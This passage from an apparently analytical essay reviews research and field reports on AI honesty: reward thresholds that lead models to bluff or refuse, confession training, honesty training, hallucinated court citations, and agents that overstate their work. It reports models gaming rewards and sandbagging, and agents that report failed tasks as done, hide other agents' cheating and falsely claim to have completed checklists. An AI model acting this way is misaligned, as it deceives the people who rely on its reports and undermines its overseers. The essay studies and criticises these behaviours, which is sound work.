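In this formula, *W*ₒ and *W*ₜ measure how much the model's verdicts vary on correct and buggy programs. A program adds 0.25 to its group's total if the two verdicts are equally likely, and nothing if the verdict is always the same. The factor *s* is how strongly training on correct programs carries over to buggy ones, and *c* is how much more reward the right verdict gets on a correct program, which in this task equals *b*. The success rate p̃ gives more weight to programs on which the verdict varies more.

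For a 3-billion-parameter coding model, *W*ₒ/*W*ₜ was 1.04 and *s* was 0.89, so κ was about 0.92. In terms of the ordinary success rate, *pr*/*b* had to be about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the start. As the model becomes sure of its verdicts on correct programs, *W*ₒ and κ shrink, and the threshold returns to 1.

The coding model's results show this dip, and also what happens when the reward for the honest verdict is too high. The last column is the average of the two before it because the test set had equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

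| *pr*/*b* | Bugs caught after 10 steps | Bugs caught after 100 steps | Correct programs accepted after 100 steps | All verdicts right after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 22% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 1.25 | 26% | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| 2.00 | 51% | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| 3.00 | 87% | 93% | 45% | 69% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model was catching no bugs after 30 steps and was still recovering when training ended. At 3.00, it caught almost every bug but rejected more than half of the correct programs, so its verdicts were less accurate overall than before training. The strong reward for finding bugs led it to report them in correct programs too, even though false accusations earned nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov had calculated that this effect would begin at a ratio of about 2.15 to 2.2.

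That ceiling is just above the ratio needed to avoid the dip, so only a narrow range of ratios avoids both problems. Removing the correct programs from training eliminated the dip, and the model caught 92% of bugs after 10 steps. After 30 steps, though, it called every program buggy, which would look like a perfect score to a developer who counted only the bugs caught.

### Generous, then cut

Practice raises the success rate, so a model that has already practised should stay honest at a lower reward. Bottman and Oblomkov propose training first with the checker at a high ratio, then lowering the reward once the success rate has risen enough to keep the ratio above 1.

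They trained the Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 77% to 87%. They then cut the reward to a level that would have given the original model a ratio of 0.95 but gave the improved one 1.06. The improved model stayed 89% to 99% honest for another 100 steps, without the large drop in honesty seen in models that had started at that reward.

The benefit was larger on the harder puzzles. The high-reward phase rewarded only valid proofs and lists, and raised the success rate from 66% to 77%. After the reward was cut, three runs stayed at least 67% honest and ended at 78% to 82%. Models that started with the lower reward fell to between 4% and 15%, and ended at 20% to 47%.

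The checker also matters during the generous phase. When the researchers used the lottery for that phase on the easier puzzles, the success rate didn't improve. After the cut, honesty fell to 29% before recovering to 83%. They haven't tried the schedule on programming, where a ratio of 3 would be above the ceiling and could teach the model to reject good code.

### When "I don't know" is the safe answer

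The same calculation applies to rewards for abstaining, where the answer with a certain payoff is "I don't know". It leads to the rule that Kalai and colleagues use, under which answering pays only if *p* exceeds *L*/(1 + *L*), where *L* is the penalty for an error. Solved for the penalty, the rule says that answering survives if

$$L < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this on school mathematics with a model whose answers were correct 70.1% of the time, which gives a critical penalty of 0.701/0.299, or 2.34. At a quarter of that penalty, two trained models abstained on 1% and 3% of problems. At four times the critical penalty, they abstained on at least 99%, including every problem that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. At a penalty 25% above the critical value, the model still answered 94% of the problems, because its accuracy rose in time to prevent a collapse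 into abstention.

Penalizing errors too heavily can make a model dishonest, because a model that has collapsed in this way claims ignorance about problems it could solve. This may partly explain why Mohamadi and colleagues' medical model almost entirely stopped answering at a penalty of 5. With no penalty, it was right about half the time, which suggests a critical value near 1. That estimate is rough because the formula requires the success rate before training.

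### What collapsed models still represent

A model that bluffs on every puzzle might have lost the ability to tell which goals follow from the facts. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe to read the right answer from the model's activations before reinforcement learning. They then applied the probe unchanged to ten models that had collapsed on the easier puzzles.

The probe still separated the two kinds of puzzle, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. On the harder puzzles, where the original probe was less accurate, the AUROC was between 0.895 and 0.953 on six collapsed models. The models' activations still contained a distinction that their answers no longer reflected, so a lack of information doesn't explain the false answers. This is much closer to the vault argument than Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, in which the model wasn't given most of the story.

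The result is less reassuring for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a lie detector, because training had shifted the scores for puzzles whose right answer was "no" towards "yes". With its original cutoff, the probe classified 55% to 98% of these puzzles as "yes", matching the model's bluff. AUROC doesn't reflect this shift because it measures only how the scores rank. A developer could correct the cutoff with fresh examples whose answers are known, but a hard-to-check task may have none.

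Wen and colleagues had less success with a probe on their programming model, where it did little better than chance at detecting faulty programs. A similar method had achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage code. The training examples for Wen and colleagues' probe included yes-or-no answers about whether the model was a helpful AI, while Bottman and Oblomkov's came from the task itself. The programming model may also have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong.

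Neither experiment tests the central claim of the vault argument, that a model can learn to imitate its checker even when every training label is right. In both, training rewarded some wrong answers and so encouraged the model to give them. A direct test would train a model only on correctly labelled easy cases, then ask it questions that its checker would get wrong but the researchers could answer.

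### Using the threshold outside the laboratory

Bottman and Oblomkov trained models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters for at most 200 steps, far less than a commercial developer would. They ran many conditions only once, and for programming they could only narrow the threshold to between 0.95 and 2.0. They also used a variant of the training algorithm. The standard version divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. They calculate that this would move the threshold on the easier puzzles from 1 to about 0.77, but they haven't tested that prediction.

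The reward was also designed to give credit for bluffs. When only valid proofs and lists earned reward, the Datalog models remained 90% to 99.5% honest throughout. If a program can verify every honest answer, a developer can stop rewarding unsupported ones. The threshold matters when one of the honest answers can't be proved, as with "this program is correct".

Even then, the model must be able to prove the other answer. An AI programmer can support "the new code is broken" with a failing test. But the harder a fault is to demonstrate, the larger the reward for demonstrating it must be. If only 5% of attempts succeed, the reward for a proven fault must be more than 20 times the reward for claiming that all is well. The model gets no reward for a justified doubt that it can't turn into a failing test. The same problem would affect a legal memo or a research summary, where "this argument is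 weak" is often true but rarely provable.

Occasional audits with a stronger checker could reduce the reward needed. If an audit exposes a share *a* of bluffs and they earn nothing, the average bluff pays (1 − *a*)*b*, and honest attempts win when

$$pr > (1-a)\,b$$

In the earlier example, where a bluff scored 0.60 and an attempt averaged 0.525, catching just over one bluff in eight would be enough. Bottman and Oblomkov cite concurrent work by Li and colleagues that used a related calculation to predict whether different audit schemes would stop models from gaming their rewards. The predictions were right in 33 of 39 runs. The developer still needs an auditor who can recognize bluffs that the ordinary checker accepts.

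## Experiments that train for honesty directly

Rewarding a model for proving faults gives it an incentive to be honest only where it can prove something. Developers can also train for honesty directly, by rewarding a model for accurately reporting what it did or by training it to imitate examples of candid answers. Both methods require developers to decide what counts as honest.

### What developers ask for

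OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, forbids models by default from lying, whether by making intentionally untrue statements or by withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. It also says a model should volunteer anything about its actions that a user might find surprising or consequential. An AI programmer that skips tests and reports that "every test I ran passed" would break this second rule.

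Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) is more explicit about misleading truths. Anthropic wants Claude never to create a false impression, even through technically true statements or selective emphasis, and to convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. Both companies also rule out white lies, which many people consider harmless.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ on whether a business customer can override a chatbot's honesty rules. In one of OpenAI's examples, a company tells a chatbot called Fred to hide that it is built on GPT-4. When a user asks, Fred replies that it isn't sure, which is false because its instructions state what it is built on. OpenAI approves of this reply because explicit instructions can override its honesty rule, though it warns that misleading people this way may break its usage policies. Anthropic also lets businesses keep the underlying model secret, but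 Claude may only avoid the question and must never deny being Claude.

For factual questions, OpenAI ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking rewards accuracy as well as honesty, since a confident lucky guess comes first. Whether training on it would teach a model to hedge depends on the scores a developer gives each outcome. With scores of 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a model with a chance *p* of being right has an expected score of 4*p* − 2 for a confident answer, 2*p* − 1 for a hedged one and 0 for no answer. Answering confidently is then best when *p* is above 50% and not answering is best when it is below, so hedging is never the best choice. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, hedging is best when *p* is between 50% and 75%.

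OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the spec's rules as a target that current models don't fully meet. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested six of the company's models on 596 short conversations covering all the rules for text. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking, and honesty was among the areas that improved. The tests did not cover agents' work. The grader, another model, was given only the conversation and a description of good behaviour, so it could judge whether a reply looked honest but not whether the reply matched what the tested model had represented internally.

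### Rewarding a separate confession

In December 2025 Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a second output, a confession, after its answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) explains that a system message then asks the model to list every instruction the answer should have followed, including unstated ones, to assess whether it followed each, and to note any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty.

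One user asked for a letter from a famous chef, with sentences alternating between 12 and 18 words. The model labelled its sentences "(12)" and "(18)" even though the counts were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

Nothing in the confession affects the reward for the answer. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, illustrate the incentives with a hard programming task that the model has a 10% chance of solving and a 50% chance of passing by a trick, so the trick earns more. Suppose that a false denial afterwards also fools the judge 50% of the time, while an honest admission convinces it 90% of the time. The expected total reward is then:

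| After using the trick | Rewards kept apart | Admission cancels the answer's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Admit it | 0.5 + 0.9 = 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Deny it | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

If the model lost its first reward by admitting the trick, training would teach it to deny everything. With separate rewards, honesty earns more reward whenever the judge is more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. This is the same threshold as Bottman and Oblomkov's, with an admission in place of a counterexample.

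Barak and colleagues expect true confessions to have the advantage because a model that used a trick can point to it, and confirming one admitted fault takes less work than searching an answer for every possible fault. An experiment in which the same judge, which was bad at counting words, graded both the answers and the confessions supports this. During training, the model learned to fool the judge about its answers with labels like those in the chef's letter, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all its failures. The judge often missed a wrong count by itself but could apparently confirm one that the model pointed out.

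In a later comparison, Barak and colleagues found that training made the model much more likely to list its misbehaviour as a failure, where before it might have said it was unsure. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly), in which the model was told that scoring above 50% would prevent its deployment. In most of the apparent misses, the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it was trying to stay under the limit. The researchers call these cases borderline, but the missing motive is probably what a developer would most want to know.

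### Whether models confess to hallucinations

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports that the model broke its instructions without admitting it in an average of 4.4% of cases. Because that figure includes cases where the model behaved well, it isn't the chance that a model will hide a failure. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research paper, the model confessed to its misbehaviour at least half the time in 11 of 12 evaluations. The summary gives these results for five evaluations of hallucination:

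| Share of cases | Confessed to a hallucination | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11% | 42.2% |

The model therefore admitted about 93% of its hallucinations. The four shares add up to only 95.3%, but even if all the missing cases were unadmitted hallucinations, the model would have admitted 84%.

Yona and colleagues read the same paper differently. They write that the ability to confess to deliberate violations "fails to transfer to hallucinations", and conclude that a model can't learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally. The figures above contradict the first claim. A weaker claim, that confession training doesn't prevent hallucinations, is correct. The training isn't meant to prevent them, and the model still hallucinated in about 42% of cases.

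Their conclusion about internal representation has better support. OpenAI found that almost all the failures a model didn't admit came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't detected its mistake. We would expect this if a model can confess only to errors it has some internal sign of.

The model also raised many false alarms, confessing to a hallucination in about 21% of the cases where it hadn't produced one. Together with the high admission rate, this corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.86, just above the 0.70 to 0.85 that Yona and colleagues found for other confidence signals. Even this figure may overstate how well the model separates the two kinds of case. Cases without a hallucination could include replies of "I don't know", which are easy to recognize as safe, and combining five evaluations can make the separation look better than it is within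 each one.

### Training on general examples of honesty

Confession training leaves the answer alone and adds an honest report. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study from Anthropic, tried to make the answers themselves honest. They used five tests in which a version of Claude gives false answers despite evidence that it has the right information:

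| Test | How the model misleads | Honesty with the best method |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 lies in a role | Near or above 80% |
| Harm pressure | Ordinary Claude Sonnet 3.7 picks wrong answers when the user seems to intend harm | Near or above 80% |
| Secret constraint | A specially trained model follows an encrypted instruction but denies having one | Near or above 80% |
| Password lock | A specially trained model does mathematics at a weaker model's level unless the prompt contains a password | 58% of unlocked performance |
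| Hidden goal | A model trained to exploit its graders' biases denies doing so | Lowest of the five |

The researchers barred every technique from using labelled answers from the tests, to imitate situations where nobody has an answer key. Instead they trained the models to imitate examples of candour unrelated to the tests. In one, an assistant instructed to play down dangerous faults in cars tells a driver with grinding brakes to keep driving. When the driver asks whether that advice was honest, the assistant admits that it wasn't.

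This training raised average honesty from 27% to 52%, and adding a prompt that asked for complete honesty raised it to 65%. Extra training on code or ordinary text had clearly less effect, so the improvement didn't come simply from the models forgetting how to lie. Adjusting the models' activations towards honesty also had less effect than this training. Adding random noise to the activations worked very well on the password-locked model but generally not elsewhere.

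Wang and colleagues also tried to give the model a separate honest mode that a marker in the prompt would switch on. The modes did not stay separate. The model still sometimes lied in the honest mode, and training that mode also made its ordinary answers more honest. If confessions work similarly, rewarding them might make the answers more honest too, but dishonest habits in the answers could also spread to the confessions.

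Lie detection was harder to improve. When the researchers quoted a model's reply back to it and asked whether the reply contained anything false, the model's verdicts had an average AUROC of 0.82. Using the honesty-trained version as the judge raised this to 0.88. Even the models trained to lie often identified their own lies, probably because they had learned to tell the lies but not to defend them in other contexts.

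### Models that researchers did not build to lie

The researchers taught three of the five models to mislead. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, argue that such implanted behaviour may be unusually narrow and easy to detect. They contrast it with two cases from ordinary development. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 invented a report of search results that it knew the user couldn't verify, and OpenAI's o3 claimed to have completed tasks it hadn't done.

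It's also uncertain whether the password-locked model is lying, since it may treat its wrong answers as correct. To test this, Wang and colleagues had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user often objected to a wrong solution, and the model then admitted the error 77% of the time. But it also retracted 40% of its correct solutions, so this is fairly weak evidence that it could tell its correct solutions from its wrong ones.

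Casademunt and colleagues studied a more natural case, Chinese models whose developers had trained them to censor political subjects. Qwen3 models often state falsehoods when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, but they sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they have the information. The researchers checked answers to 90 questions against more than 1,500 facts. Training on general honesty data, none of it about these subjects, was again among the most reliable ways to get true answers. Showing the model examples of truthful answers also worked, though no method removed every falsehood.

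Another successful method dropped the chat format and had the model continue a document instead. In the document, a biased Chinese AI answers a question and an "Unbiased AI" then corrects it. This extracts information but doesn't make the chatbot honest, because the model is writing as a different character.

The censored models are better evidence about commercial systems than models built for an experiment, but their developers deliberately trained them to suppress certain information. A model that invents search results probably learned to do this as a side effect of its rewards, and no list of forbidden subjects explains when it will happen. Anthropic's two tests of ordinary Claude don't provide evidence about this unintended kind of dishonesty either, because in both tests the prompt gives the model a reason to lie.

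### Claims that graders cannot check

The secret-constraint test comes closest to showing that honesty training can affect such claims. In one case, Wang and colleagues asked the model what a secret instruction said and gave it the letters "mkxtm xtva fhfxgm ebdx abza wktft". The model denied knowing of any secret instruction. After honesty training on unrelated examples, and with an honesty prompt, it correctly reported that the instruction was to "treat each moment like high drama". The researchers could detect the false denial and measure the improvement only because they had chosen the cipher.

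This is still much easier than most hard-to-check work. The model faced a direct question with a definite answer, and it had already obeyed such instructions, which showed that it could read them. Honesty training was also the last stage, so no later reinforcement learning rewarded the model for going back to denial. Wang and colleagues did not test whether their methods would withstand such training.

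Confession training takes place during reinforcement learning, and Barak and colleagues note that the judge needs no labels for whether the answer was good. They hope to use the method across all of a model's training tasks. But the judge must be more likely to accept a true confession than a false one. A wrong word count is easy to confirm once the model points to the sentence, but a weak argument in a legal memo is hard to confirm even after the model admits to it. True and false confessions about the memo could therefore be equally convincing, in which case the reward would no longer favour honesty.

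A suitable experiment would use faults that the researchers can identify but the judge can't confirm, even with the model's help. If the model kept admitting those faults throughout training, that would be good evidence that its honesty had generalized beyond what the judge could reward. The experiment would not cover problems that nobody thought to ask about. Barak and colleagues acknowledge that a model might leave such problems out of an otherwise honest confession.

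### Whether honesty training improves the product

Honesty training raises accuracy when a model has been withholding correct answers. The password-locked model recovered much of its mathematical ability, and the Qwen3 models stated more correct facts. Customers would count both as improvements, but many ordinary hallucinations occur because the model has no better answer.

Confessions could help with hallucinations if a product acted on them. In the five hallucination evaluations, withholding every answer that came with a confession would have reduced hallucinations from about 42% of cases to about 3%. It would also have removed about a fifth of the replies that contained no hallucination. A product could instead keep those replies by showing the confession as a warning. So far, OpenAI presents confessions mainly as a tool for monitoring models and describes its experiment as a small-scale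 proof of concept.

Some customers may prefer less honesty. The company that runs Fred wants to keep its supplier secret, and a business that uses a model as its press officer may not want it to volunteer news of a recall. Wang and colleagues also recognize that honesty training could make a model less capable or cause it to refuse harmless role-play. In these cases, a developer could keep the honest version for internal use and question it about the faults of the version on sale, which would help users only if the developer fixed those faults.

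## Observations of AI systems in paid and professional use

Records of AI errors in professional use depend on who was checking, and they contain mostly the errors that are easiest to catch. Researchers running an experiment choose the questions and usually know the answers, but an error in paid work comes to light only if a customer, an opponent or an auditor looks for it.

### Invented cases in court filings

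Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court cases in which someone relied on material that AI had made up. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries by 23 November 2026. The best known is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 injury claim against an airline. Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the opposing lawyers questioned the citations, the two submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

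New cases seem to be declining. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better models and tools, which fits Queen and Zou's finding that some new models rarely invent references.

The recent decline is probably smaller than it looks. freeCodeCamp's *That's Embarrassing* gives a total of 1,633 cases for late June, so the database grew by about 700 in the next five months, but the third and fourth quarters account for only 493 cases. Most of the other 200 or so are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found later, and the counts for recent quarters will probably rise in the same way.

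An error enters the database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it, and Charlotin finds the decision. "I can only cover cases where people got caught," he told Hiltzik (2025) for *AI ‘hallucinations’ are a growing problem for the legal profession*. With a few exceptions, he includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material.

This selection can hide a change in the kind of error people make. Suppose courts notice 60% of filings that cite invented cases but only 10% of filings that misdescribe real ones. With 100 filings of each kind, courts would record 70 of the 200 faulty filings. If filings with invented cases then fell to 50 and filings that misdescribe real ones rose to 200, courts would record only 50, although the total had risen to 250.

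There are some signs that AI errors in court filings are shifting away from invented citations. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Invented citations are still the most common error in the record as a whole. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes an analysis of 3,609 documented errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations.

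By contrast, when Fan and colleagues checked models' claims on academic research questions, more claims misused a real source than cited an invented one, even when the models had no web search. Academic questions differ from court filings, so the comparison is loose, but we would expect this difference if courts mainly catch the errors that are easy to find. A quick search shows that a case doesn't exist, while someone has to read a real case to see that a brief misdescribes it.

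### How errors get past expert review

On 9 April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, a prestigious Wall Street law firm, filed an emergency motion in a New York bankruptcy court on behalf of the liquidators of the Prince group of companies. AI tools had invented citations in the motion and misquoted real authorities. Nine days later a partner, Andrew Dietderich, apologized to Judge Martin Glenn in a letter described in *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors* (Wilbur, 2026). The firm trains its lawyers to "trust nothing and verify everything", and its manual requires them to check every AI-generated citation independently. Dietderich admitted that the team had not followed these rules and that the firm's ordinary citation check had also missed the errors.

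Lawyers at Boies Schiller Flexner, the opposing firm, found the false citations. They had a motive that the other firm's own reviewers lacked, because a false citation discredits the side that filed it. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, also lists arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes. Opposing lawyers have no such motive to point out a weak argument, because they benefit from it, and the client may never learn why the case went badly.

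Judges' offices make the same mistakes. In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit removed a federal judge in Mississippi from a case about restrictions on teaching, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The judge's temporary restraining order had cited an appeal decision that didn't exist, quoted invented passages of legislation and attributed declarations to fictitious people. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. The judge called the errors clerical, but the appeals court disagreed and vacated the injunction.

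Scientific publishing usually has no opposing party who gains by finding a mistake. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues checked the references in 2.47 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title appeared in none of four major databases. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, and the rate rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. They suspect language models, but they don't rule out paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers) or changes in how databases index papers.

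Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers. A title search would have revealed these errors, but evidently no author, reviewer or editor had done one. Topaz told CBS News (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*) that an AI app for polishing text had added a fake citation to one of his own papers, and that it got through several rounds of review before an editor noticed. Errors that are easy to check can remain for years if nobody has a reason to check them.

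### Who pays for a false statement

In court cases, the person who filed the document usually bears the consequences. Legal Reader puts recorded monetary sanctions at just over $1.15 million. The database listed 1,100 US cases for 2025 and the first half of 2026, so the average is only about $1,000 per case. A lost case or a damaged reputation can cost far more. Courts have also refused to let lawyers shift the blame to others. Wilbur cites an Alberta appeal decision that held a lawyer responsible for invented citations in a document drafted by an outside contractor.

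A business can be liable for what its chatbot tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

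Willison (2026) quotes a general argument for this rule. A company that hired people to write summaries would be liable for inaccuracies in them. If using AI removed that liability, companies would have a reason to replace writers, lawyers and doctors with AI. Such liability gives businesses a reason to demand accurate chatbots, but only for statements that a customer can prove false, as Moffatt could by pointing to a written policy that contradicted the chatbot.

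Lawyers use AI despite publicity about cases it has invented. A Thomson Reuters survey that Wilbur cites found that 63% of lawyers had used it at work, though only 12% did so regularly. In a 2026 Law360 Pulse survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The surveys did not measure trust, and inaccuracy may have slowed adoption or confined it to tasks that lawyers can check quickly. Still, buyers evidently find the tools worthwhile at current error rates, which limits how much they press developers to reduce them.

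### Agents that oversell their work

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, runs AI agents on long programming and research projects, often without supervision. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which Redwood published in April 2026, he reported that the agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often overstated what they had done, played down problems, and stopped early while claiming to have finished. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that a program could not easily check. In his experience, models' ability to make work look good is improving faster than their ability to do it well.

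His examples resemble the overnight programmer whose summary says that the new code works:

- An agent ran an existing script to set up new development machines. The script printed errors showing that it had failed, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the machines.
- He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can switch between jobs while it waits for one to finish. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested had not changed. The agent's report presented the old versions as kept for "backward compatibility".
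- Agents built a set of questions that each required several steps, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and mentioned no problem.
- Several agents worked in parallel to raise a numerical score, and one of them cheated. Another agent, which had to merge their approaches and describe the differences, did not clearly flag the cheating. Greenblatt wasted time tuning the merged version.

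When Greenblatt asked directly whether the work was complete or had problems, the models usually gave a truthful answer at once. He hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The nearest case involved a safeguard he had added, which let agents stop only after writing that they had thoroughly completed the task and the whole checklist. They sometimes wrote this when they hadn't. Otherwise the models mostly misled by omission, which Anthropic's rules forbid.

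The agents were also badly calibrated about their own work. Greenblatt almost never saw one report that it might have done a poor job. When an agent reported failure, it tended to attribute the failure to something outside its control or claim that a difficult result was impossible.

Having a second model review the work helped, but some agents wrote reports that convinced reviewers the agents had achieved something they hadn't. This occasionally happened even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. He estimates that tailoring prompts and reviews to his projects solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one.

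### Rewards for apparent success, or lack of ability

Greenblatt suspects that reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks causes most of this. The agents tended to skip parts of a task that they were likely to fail and that a program couldn't easily check. If a grader penalizes a visible failure but overlooks a missing part, training favours leaving that part out and not mentioning it. He calls this tendency apparent-success-seeking, and thinks it consists of many habits that training reinforced, not a deliberate plan to deceive.

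Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments make this mechanism plausible, since their models learned to bluff when bluffs received more reward than honest attempts. But Greenblatt infers the cause from the agents' behaviour and has not seen how Anthropic graded them in training.

Much of the behaviour could instead come from a lack of ability. A model may lose track of a long task, overlook a flaw, or fail to understand that relaxing a requirement makes the result worthless. Greenblatt accepts that he can't tell which explanation is right for many of his examples. One of his observations favours lack of ability. Opus 4.6 left far fewer tasks badly incomplete than Opus 4.5, and he attributes this mostly to its larger context window (the amount of text a model can take into account at once), which grew from 200,000 tokens to a million.

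When asked directly, the models answered truthfully, so they could recognize the faults. This seems to favour the other explanation, but they may not have recognized the faults until they were asked. A question such as "do you notice any issues?" hints that there may be one, and Greenblatt once had an agent keep asking where the issue was when there was none. The failed setup script is harder to excuse, since the agent could see the error messages when it reported success.

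Comparing how agents report their own and other agents' faults would help separate the two explanations. If an agent described a flaw in another agent's code but left out the same flaw in its own, lack of ability could not explain the omission. In Greenblatt's experience, agents often failed to mention other agents' cheating too, though he thinks the cheating agents' misleading reports were partly to blame.

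A model's report may be wrong because the model forgot or missed something, or because graders rewarded it for appearing to succeed. The difference matters more to a developer who has to improve the model than to a manager who has to act on the report tomorrow. More capable models should forget and miss less, but if graders have rewarded a model for appearing to succeed, greater ability could also make its reports more convincing.

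These are one expert's impressions. Greenblatt did not count how often each fault occurred or compare the models blind. He pushes agents to the limit of what they can do, and he expects the problems to be much rarer when a programmer works closely with an agent on ordinary tasks. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, oversold its work less but was less competent on loosely specified tasks. Newer models have replaced the two versions of Claude he mainly used.

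He gave a probability of about 70% that within a year, by April 2027, the behaviour would be greatly reduced or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to usefulness. He gave about 45% that it would be virtually eliminated by then. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as his own tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He also thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking the work is almost as hard as doing it.

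These forecasts could all be true, because developers could remove the faults that users notice without affecting the rest. A drop in complaints by next April would support the first two forecasts but wouldn't count against the third.

### A systematic count of overclaiming

A larger sample and a fixed procedure can correct for some of the weaknesses of one person's experience. In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on real requests to K-Dense Web, a research agent that their company sells to scientists. They drew 200 sessions at random and kept the 178 that all nine models were willing to attempt. Each model received only the user's first message and any attached files, and worked alone with the same tools, including web search and a command line. This produced 1,602 attempts in August 2026.

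The requests had no answer key, so three language models from different developers judged every attempt. Each judge received the final answer and a list of every action and error, and could open the files that the attempt had produced. The researchers removed the names of the models. The judges scored eight qualities from 0 to 10 and tagged any of 16 faults that they found. The most frequent was overclaiming, which they tagged in 31.4% of the 4,806 assessments. These are the results for six of the models:

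| Model | Scientific accuracy (0–10) | Assessments tagged for overclaiming |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.12 | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.64 | 9.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.31 | 32.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 6.98 | 32% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 5.49 | 68.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4.69 | 44% |

Brueckner and colleagues conclude that overclaiming does not rise or fall with overall capability. In their main example, Opus 5 and Luna had nearly equal overall scores (7.62 and 7.46), but Opus 5 overclaimed more than three times as often.

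The table shows only that, among these six models, those with higher scientific accuracy generally overclaimed less, with Gemma the only clear exception. The test itself partly produces this pattern, because a judge who finds an unsupported claim has reason both to tag it and to lower the accuracy score. Nemotron 3 Ultra, the least accurate of the nine models, also overclaimed less often than Gemini 3.6 Flash, but 64.6% of Nemotron's attempts ended before completion, and an agent that never reaches its final report has less opportunity to overclaim. Capability therefore explains only some of the variation.

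GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the lowest rate, was also one of the three judges, and it scored the overall quality of its own work 0.83 points higher than the other judges did. A similar bias in its tagging can't explain the difference between its rate and that of Gemini 3.6 Flash, because each judge supplied only a third of the assessments. The published rates imply that the other two judges tagged Sol's work in at most 9.6% of their assessments, even if Sol never tagged it, and tagged Gemini 3.6 Flash's work in at least 52%, even if Sol tagged every attempt.

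The difference between Sol and Opus 5 is less certain. Sol scored Opus 5's work about 1.8 points lower than the other judges did, so it may also have applied many of the overclaiming tags on that work. The judges often disagreed. Of all attempts, 54.4% received an overclaiming tag from at least one judge, but only 26.9% received one from two or more. No human expert scored the work, so it is unknown how often scientists would agree with the tags.

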